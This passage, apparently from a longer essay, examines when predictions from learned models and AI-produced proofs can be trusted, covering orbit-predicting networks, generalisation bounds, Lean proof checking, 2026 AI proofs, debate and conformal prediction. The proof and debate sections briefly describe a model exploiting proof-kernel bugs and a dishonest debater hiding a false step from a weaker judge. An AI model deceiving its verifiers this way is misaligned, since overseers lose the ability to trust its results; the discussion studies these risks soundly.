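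Zakharova considers a weaker version of the second claim, which would also cover predictions drawn from enough data by methods that filter out errors. She objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, and leaves unclear how knowledge could come from a principle that is not itself known. The weaker version still seems preferable, because it does not require AlphaFold to have found a principle.

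### Networks that predict orbits

Nobody can check whether AlphaFold has found the principle of protein folding without knowing the principle. Planetary orbits make a better test because we already know Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it had not seen.

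They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces in thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law is:

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues applied a simple method to the true positions, velocities and masses, and the program then recovered Newton's law all five times.

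One objection is that the orbits did not contain enough information to determine the forces. A light planet's own mass barely affects its path, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and still obtained a false law.

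They also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got mostly poor results. These models are now old, the test covered only five solar systems, and they did not state in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design and obtained the force law with three changes. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, added noise to the training positions so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the network could use.

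The last change matters because of how Newton's laws work. Over a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

If the Sun's mass is fixed, the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network that receives just two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues measured how well they could read each kind of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is a perfect fit:

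| Positions available | Fit to the force | Fit to the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more positions made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between these networks by test score would have picked Kepler's method over Newton's.

This is progress on the original failure, but it depended on already knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, and looked for the force because they knew it mattered. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough to determine the third. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would cope better in unfamiliar situations.

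Results for other phenomena are mixed. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. If researchers can extract an explicit formula from a network, they can test the formula directly without having to settle what the network has learned. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for extracting such formulas.

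### Building known laws into a network

Engineers who already know a law can build it into the network. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), networks without such structure tend to violate conservation laws when they simulate a system for a long time. A Hamiltonian network avoids this for energy. It takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H, which stands for the energy. The software then calculates the motion from H:

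rate of change of q = slope of H in q's partner p
rate of change of p = −(slope of H in q)

The rate at which H itself changes is then:

(slope in q × slope in p) − (slope in p × slope in q) = 0

We can derive that the simulated system conserves H, the energy function the network has learned, whatever weights training produces, apart from rounding and step-size errors in the software. But H may not be the true energy. For example, if a mass on a spring has energy p²/2 + q²/2 and the network has learned p²/2 + 1.1 × q²/2, the simulated spring conserves H but oscillates about 5% too fast. After ten cycles, it is about half a cycle ahead of the real one.

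The built-in law may also be wrong for the system. *LaWM* (2026) points out that most earlier networks of this type assumed that energy is conserved, whereas real moving objects lose energy to friction or gain it from motors. LaWM lets energy change through learned forces.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang and Priye, 2026) builds in only general constraints, such as that friction can remove energy but never add it, and leaves the network to learn the details. Wang and Priye wanted the network to handle changed conditions, since an unconstrained network may keep using the law it saw in training after that law changes. In one test with a changed condition, their network predicted 2 to 17 times better than a linear model.

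Such constraints can also help researchers find the rest of a law. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered the law of gravity from orbits. However, known principles support only the parts of a model that engineers base on them. AlphaFold's designers encoded some facts about biology, but they could not encode a general principle of protein folding because nobody knew one.

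### Deriving reliability from learning theory

Learning theorists try to derive something else, namely how often a trained predictor will be wrong. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a predictor can do on new cases than on its training examples. A simple one takes three steps:

1. Take one fixed rule and n random examples. The chance that its error rate on the examples understates its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
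2. If training could have produced any of N rules, the chance that at least one of them misleads in this way is at most N times as large.
3. Call the acceptable chance of failure δ, set it equal to N × e^(−2nε²), and solve for ε.

The result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

The physicists' collision network had 360,000 weights between its inner layers. If the computer stores each weight in 32 bits, those weights alone allow 2^11,520,000 possible rules, and ln N is about 8 million. With 2.6 million training examples, the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by at most 124 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any true error rate.

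A held-out test gives a much smaller margin because the network is already fixed when the test begins, so N is 1. With 500,000 test examples and a 5% chance of failure, the margin shrinks to 0.17 percentage points. This guarantee requires only a measurement and a short theorem, and the longer derivation could not provide it. Theorists have found tighter bounds for some networks, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that networks still do better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

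Simon and colleagues argue that a better theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They point out that researchers can record every step of training and easily repeat their experiments. They also cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and regularities that appear across very different networks. They envisage a theory that would predict average behaviour accurately instead of bounding the worst case, and that would include a statement of where it fails.

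Such a theory could give a predictor some of the support that Newton's law gives to the prediction of the comet's return, because evidence from many other networks would also be evidence about the one in use. The theory is still at an early stage. Some of its best results are scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. Simon and colleagues list these alongside Kepler's laws as examples of simple empirical laws.

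Even with a mature theory of this kind, someone using a predictor as an oracle could not tell from an average error rate whether a particular answer is wrong. The bounds above also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which a theory of training cannot establish. The COVID-19 networks could have met such a bound at the hospitals that supplied their images and still failed elsewhere. To apply a theory of learning to AlphaFold, biologists would have to establish which new proteins are similar enough to those in its training data.

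## Answers that come with a checkable proof

Sometimes a user can check an answer without knowing anything about its source. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2^67 − 1 had smaller factors, but nobody had found them. Cole reportedly said the search took him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could check the answer with one long multiplication, even if they thought Cole was a fraud.

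A more recent example is the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, about when a map made of polynomials is reversible. It implies that such a map cannot send two inputs to the same output if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. According to monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample*, the map consists of three polynomials, its determinant is always −2, and it sends three different inputs to one output. A student can confirm this by calculating the determinant and substituting the three inputs into the polynomials.

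Some answers are harder to check. If a source finds a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, it can show the solution, and the user can check it against each bracket in the formula. If the source replies that no solution exists, nobody knows a general way to give a short written proof that it is right.

### How a proof assistant works

Most mathematical results need a long argument, and a person reading it may miss a mistake. A proof assistant is a program that checks arguments written in a formal language. Lean, the one behind most of the AI proofs of 2026, has a small core called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, suppose a proof already contains these lines:

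1. If x is divisible by 4, then x is divisible by 2.
2. x is divisible by 4.

The kernel accepts "x is divisible by 2" as the next line because line 1 has the form "if P, then Q", line 2 is P, and the new line is Q. The check doesn't depend on what "divisible" means or on whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator.

The prover's reliability therefore hardly affects how far an accepted proof can be trusted. Suppose the kernel wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. If a model gets one proof in ten right, an accepted proof has a 99.999% chance of being valid. If it gets only one in a thousand right, the chance is still 99.9%. The toxicity predictor described earlier wrongly flagged one harmless compound in 20, so the reliability of its flags depended far more on what share of the compounds were toxic.

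This calculation assumes that bad proofs get through by accident. A model that searches for faults in the kernel could get them through much more often. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, points out that Lean has had at least one bug that made this possible. One defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to have the same bug.

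Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Most people will have to take somebody else's word that the check succeeded, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it, and two people who run the same kernel on the same file should get the same result.

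### The four-colour dispute

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that this was a new kind of mathematics, because no one had read the whole proof. Mathematicians accepted it partly because they believed the computer had worked correctly. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long proofs by hand also depend on beliefs of this sort, such as the belief that the reader's memory and arithmetic are sound.

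The reply seems right, but Tymoczko had identified a practical weakness. Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one problem, and a mistake in them could have gone unnoticed. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof in Coq, another proof assistant. Readers then had to trust only Coq's kernel, which other people had already used on many unrelated proofs.

### Checking what a theorem says

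A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem concerns whole numbers above zero, but a careless author may write it in Lean like this:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

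People tend to discover a wrong definition in a formal proof, because it would probably make the theorem false, and nobody can prove a false statement. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define its terms, and Xena knows of nobody who has checked all the definitions that matter. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded.

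Statements that are too weak are more dangerous, because they may still be provable. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

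A theorem's name doesn't reliably show what has been proved either. In the forum post *New Member*, Washburn (2025) offered a complete Lean proof of a theorem named "yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap", built on his own framework. Physicists still regard the mass gap as an open problem.

### Two proofs from 2026

The real Yang–Mills problem concerns a type of theory that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces between elementary particles, and their predictions agree very well with experiments. But nobody had shown that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The usual approach is to divide space and time into a grid of tiny cells, define the theory on that grid, and shrink the cells towards zero. The hard part is showing that the theory approaches a definite limit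 as the cells shrink.

OpenAI's model produced a checkable proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026), and the proof assistant Lean checked it. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, which accepted it in November. The committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer had settled whether the proof was valid, and that the hard part was judging whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

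At first, the committee found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, defining a square as a figure with four equal sides is too weak, because other diamonds also fit the definition. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Without these tests, someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would have believed slightly more than it established.

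Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. This does not affect whether the theorem is true, and no kernel could have detected it.

The five experts still do not fully understand the proof. They used an OpenAI model to help them study the code (Antipov, 2026, *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*). But they can be confident in the theorem because they understand the statement and Lean has checked the steps.

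The second result is much shorter. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) describes a five-page paper in which an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem in December 2026. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space is an operator, and its axis is an invariant subspace because the rotation keeps every point of the axis on the axis. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space with both lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than a single point or the whole space. "Bounded" means that there is a limit to how much the operator stretches anything, and "closed" means that the subspace includes the limits of its own sequences. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

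The type of space matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built such operators in the 1980s for Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. If the formal statement had been about Banach spaces, the proof would have repeated their work. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from Go Check Yourself, a small website that audits such proofs, traced every term in the statement back to Lean's standard library and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also ran the proof through three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, and all three accepted it.

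As a further test, they deleted the word "closed" from the theorem. The altered version is false, because anyone can get an invariant subspace by taking a point v and combining the points that the operator T produces from it:

v, T(v), T(T(v)), …

The operator turns any combination of these points into another combination of them. Lean correctly rejected the proof of the altered theorem, which is good evidence that the original depended on the condition.

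Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper in 2023 arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have such a subspace. A reader who could not follow any of the arguments can now tell which side is wrong without comparing the reputations of Enflo and an AI model.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A written proof is sometimes too long to be useful, or nobody knows how to write one. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power instead asks random questions of a prover that may be far more powerful and may give false answers. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to verify the number of solutions to a puzzle such as 3-SAT, which also lets a verifier check that a puzzle has none.

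They first turn the puzzle into a formula that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other combination, so that the sum over all combinations is the number of solutions. The verifier then checks the prover's claim about the sum. The method works for other formulas too, and a small one shows how:

f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

With x and y each 0 or 1, the four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. Suppose the prover falsely claims the sum is 12.

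1. The verifier asks for the sum over y, with x left open. The true answer is 5x + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11 for the two values of x. A prover who claimed 12 has to send something else, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 45, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 45. The true figure is 38.
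3. The verifier asks for f(7, y) with y left open. The true answer is 10y + 14. To reach 45, the prover has to send another false formula, such as 17y + 14.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and calculates f(7, 4) directly. It is 54, but the prover's formula gives 82, so the claim was false.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks each value from a million numbers, a lying prover has at most about two chances in a million of escaping detection. With 100 variables, adding up the values directly would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, but this method takes 100 rounds and a single value of f. The formulas that come from 3-SAT have curved graphs, which can cross more often, so the verifier has to pick from a larger range. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it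 takes.

These theorems hold even if the prover is dishonest, as long as the question is an exact mathematical one and the prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices.

### Debate

Most questions people ask an AI system do not translate into formulas. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems argue opposite sides while a weaker judge decides who wins. Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of a million receipts. The judge asks each for the total of the first half and of the second half. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and if one accountant is honest, the judge can read that receipt and rule against the other.

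The two systems must oppose each other, but two copies of one model may share a mistake and never argue about it. The judge must also be right about the last step. Most importantly, the honest debater must be able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can prevent this, for example by making a 100-step argument with one false step that neither debater can identify. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of picking the false step.

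Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They gave the debaters different jobs, a little like the split between generator and estimator in the Scientist AI proposal:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
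4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. It only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot refute, and a prover that does not know where the flaw is cannot refute them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts make little difference to its conclusion.

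The theorem requires a stable argument, which is a demanding condition. If a conclusion needs all of 100 independent steps to be true, reducing the probability of each step from 100% to 99% reduces the probability of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion needed any 60 of the 100 steps, its probability would barely change. The theorem therefore suits questions on which many pieces of evidence point the same way, and nobody has shown that most important questions are of this kind. It also assumes that training produces debaters who play the game well.

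Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations verified by software, which gave the judges evidence they could rely on. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

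### Claims about the world

None of these methods can certify that it will rain next Tuesday. A proof assistant could check that rain follows from a set of equations and this morning's measurements, but it could not check whether the thermometers were accurate or whether the equations describe the atmosphere well enough. Likewise, a statistician could prove that a drug trial's figures were calculated correctly, but not that the drug will help the next patient, who may differ from everyone in the trial.

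The Yang–Mills result has the same limit. It shows that the theory is consistent enough to define, but physicists believe that nature follows such theories because of particle accelerator experiments. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, makes the general point that experiments tie physics, unlike mathematics, to the real world.

Debate can use some facts about the world, because a judge can read a barometer or look up a patient's records. But a debate about a forecast has to end in claims the judge can check today, and nobody can check next Tuesday's weather until it happens. A farmer who has to decide on Monday whether to cut the hay can only check how earlier forecasts turned out.

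## What past success says about the next prediction

The farmer could consult several track records, which support different conclusions. One covers weather forecasting in general, another covers the service that issued this forecast, and a third covers only the days when that service predicted something surprising, such as frost in June.

A method's general record is usually the least informative evidence about the next prediction. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that nobody can work out how often deep learning (training networks with many layers) has succeeded in science, because there is no list of the failed attempts. Those failures also shouldn't count against a particular network that works well. Similarly, the replication failures in psychology are a reason to doubt a new psychology paper, but not to doubt the predicted return of Halley's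 comet.

### Counting successes

Suppose a predictor gets n cases right in a row. If it fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A surgeon who has tried a new technique 30 times, and seen it go well all 30 times, can be 95% confident only that things go wrong in less than about 10% of operations. Statisticians get this limit from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts when none has failed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

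| Successes without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

Some engineers need far lower failure rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Confirming this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft in constant flight. Engineers can also rely on models of a system's structure or on good engineering practice. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini noted that these arguments also ran into limits as requirements became stricter.

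The rule gives an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. After 300 successes, someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely should expect a failure in about 0.33% of cases. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 0.17%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no failures to count, and that a cautious upper limit can backfire when used in later decisions. They recommend starting from everything already known about the case.

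The rule also assumes that nobody picked the predictor because of its run of successes. If a laboratory trains 100 networks that each fail 1% of the time, about five of them will pass 300 tests without an error. Someone who sees only those five will underestimate their failure rate.

### Cases of a new kind

Most importantly, the rule assumes that future cases are drawn in the same way as the past ones. Suppose a predictor has passed 3,000 trials without a failure, which limits its failure rate to 0.1%. If 1% of future cases are of a kind that nobody tested, the record does not rule out failure on every one of them:

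overall limit = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

The limit is now 11 times as high. More trials of the familiar kind cannot bring it below 1%, but 300 successful trials of the new kind would reduce it to about 0.11%. (Each limit could be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence that both hold would be at least 90%.) People can run those trials only if they know the new kind of case exists.

### New predictions and known data

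Some successes are guaranteed. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, imagines a scientist who measures two quantities twice and draws a straight line through the two points. The line fits both measurements, but only because the scientist used them to draw it. If a third measurement also fell on the line, that would be a real success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who had put the odds at a billion to one against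 the second person having a reliable method should now be nearly certain that they have one.

Some philosophers deny that it matters in itself whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the data were seen. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that these grounds, rather than the timing, give it extra support. Colin Howson pointed out that data can strongly support a hypothesis that was built from them. If 30% of the tickets in a large random sample from an urn are black, the sample strongly supports the hypothesis that about 30% of all the tickets in the urn are black.

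According to Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, fitting known data may be a bad method only when the people doing it do not guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the data as well as the pattern. One safeguard is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised in the 1970s:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

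A curve's score is its log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the data, minus its number of parameters. A curve with 3 parameters and a log-likelihood of −20 scores −23. A curve with 10 parameters may fit better, with a log-likelihood of −15, but it scores −25, so the simpler curve will probably predict better.

Learned predictors are usually tested on held-out examples to guard against overfitting. But these examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so they are new only in a weak sense. Mario Alai holds that a successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if it was improbable beforehand and differs in kind from the data that went into the theory. A famous example comes from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow. This sounded absurd, but experimenters found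 the spot.

### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

Fresnel also thought that light was a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that physicists no longer believe in. Scientific realists nevertheless regard this kind of success as a sign of truth. Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". John Worrall describes the realists' puzzle with the example of electrons. If nothing like them exists, how could theories about them predict so much of what happens in particle accelerators? Musgrave sets out this no-miracles argument as follows:

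1. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact.
2. The best explanation of a theory's consistent success in new predictions is that the theory is true.
3. So it is reasonable to believe that such a theory is true.

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied by listing once-successful theories whose central objects, according to current science, do not exist. These objects include the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off), caloric (a fluid that supposedly carried heat) and the ether. He guessed that there were six such theories for every successful one that still seems to describe real things. Many philosophers read this as a pessimistic induction, an argument that the central objects of today's successful theories will probably also turn out not to exist.

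Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answer that scientists kept the parts of these theories that produced the successes. Chang's *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* disputes this for caloric, arguing that beliefs scientists later rejected were central to its success. Kyle Stanford suspects that the answer relies on hindsight, since realists use current theories to decide both which old ideas were true and which produced the successes. Psillos points to Mercury's orbit, where Einstein could see what Newton's law had got right before he had a replacement for it. Newton's law accounted for 531 arcseconds of the orbit's shift per century and left only about 43 unexplained.

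Other critics say that the list of abandoned theories is a poor sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that, with the number of papers doubling every 15 to 20 years, these theories date from the first 5% of all scientific work. Since the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have mostly survived, Fahrbach expects them to last. Brad Wray replies that someone could have said the same in 1890 or 1950 and been wrong. Wray's reply is a fair warning against counting papers, but it treats the evidence for every generation's theories as equally good. The chapter *Realism* objects that the pessimistic induction discounts the present evidence for all sciences without examining any of it.

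How likely a successful theory is to be true also depends on the share of all theories that are true. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 theories are true and all of these succeed, while 5% of the 980 false ones, or 49, succeed too. Only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29%, are then true. If half of the 1,000 theories had been true, the figure would be 95%. Nobody knows the actual share. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender) argues that this explains why the two sides keep talking past each other. *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* (Henderson 2017) objects that such calculations treat a theory as randomly drawn from a population, which the no-miracles argument does not do.

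Laudan's list is less of a problem for people who only want predictions. As Musgrave notes, "all swans are white" is false because Australasia has black swans, but it works well for birdwatchers in Europe. When a new theory replaces an old one, it usually explains where the old one can still be used, as relativity did for Newton's laws. Until then, users are at risk because nobody knows where the old theory will fail.

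### Duede's argument about past accuracy

Duede argues that past accuracy alone cannot justify belief in the reliability of a deep learning model:

1. A high score on a test set is evidence of reliability elsewhere only if the test represents the cases to come.
2. In many fields, extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and there are so many possible ones that a test set can miss most of them.
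3. Training can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use, the problem of underspecification described earlier.
4. Because the models are opaque, scientists cannot inspect them to find out which will fail, or when.
5. So scientists cannot rely on test performance alone.

Duede does not conclude that trust in these models is always unjustified, only that it needs some further basis.

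The second step is weaker than it looks. If the 3,000 successful trials were a random sample of the cases to come, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, no matter how many rare kinds of case there are. But a limit on the failure rate does not limit the damage each failure causes. A model that prices flood insurance could be right about 99.9% of houses and still bankrupt the insurer. The third step is also mainly a problem when the cases change, because models with equally good records on a random sample all get the same limit on their failure rate for cases like those in the sample.

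The same argument may also apply to scientific theories. In 1850 Newton's theory had an excellent record. General relativity would have fitted the same observations just as well, but nobody had thought of it. The two theories disagree noticeably about strong gravity and very high speeds, and the record contained no clear cases of either. So the record alone could not justify trusting Newton's theory everywhere. Duede could reply that scientists can inspect a theory's assumptions. This is a real advantage, but nobody could have learned from Newton's equations at what speed they become inaccurate.

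Instruments are a harder test for the argument. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists knew about pH. Duede thinks people were justified in relying on such instruments because a steady physical process connected them to what they measured, and careful tests had shown when they worked. A network's output, by contrast, depends on a learned formula.

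But early users had to learn from experience that the process was steady, so their trust also depended on a record. A more important difference may be how many ways cases can vary. Testing a thermometer at every degree from 0 to 100 takes 101 measurements, but even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, and it is hard to know in advance which differences will affect a network's answer. Duede's argument therefore applies whenever people extend a record to untested kinds of cases, but it is a more serious problem for networks because their users have trouble telling which cases are of a new kind.

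### Calibration and conformal prediction

Many predictors give probabilities along with their answers. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Users can then treat a doubtful answer differently from a confident one. But calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but no help to a farmer.

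Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested whether methods stay calibrated on cases unlike those they were trained on. They created artificial data in which every point belonged to one of two classes, so they knew the true probabilities. Most points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, and in that region all six methods were reasonably well calibrated. They then tested the methods on points 80 to 120 units away, and on others 700 to 1,000 units away. A sensible method should become less certain there, because its training data included nothing similar. None of the four deep learning methods did so consistently, and three of them gave predictions with almost no uncertainty. The other two, both statistical methods, became less certain, although one behaved oddly. The study covered only a few simple datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising from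 it.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a range of answers and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. To use it with a temperature forecast:

1. Take 99 past days that played no part in training, and note how far off the forecast was on each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 2.1 degrees.
3. If tomorrow's forecast is 18 degrees, give the range from 15.9 to 20.1.

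The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true temperature. Tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true for any model, however bad, although a bad model will produce wide ranges.

The guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If storms make up 10% of days, 90% ranges could be right on every calm day and wrong in every storm. The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source, but it still fails when new cases differ in kind from old ones. If one case in ten is of a new kind and the ranges miss all of these, coverage would fall from 90% to 81%. Calibration and conformal prediction therefore make a past record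 more useful for familiar cases, but they don't extend it to unfamiliar ones.

### Why a theory's record seems to reach further

People extend the record of a good theory to cases unlike any in it, as when astronomers first applied Newton's law to distant pairs of stars. To see whether the record itself justifies this, consider someone who has three hypotheses about a predictor and then watches it pass 300 tests:

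| Hypothesis | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It works on every kind of case | 1% | 20% |
| It works only on the kinds tested | 4% | 80% |
| It fails on 5% of cases of every kind | 95% | almost 0% |

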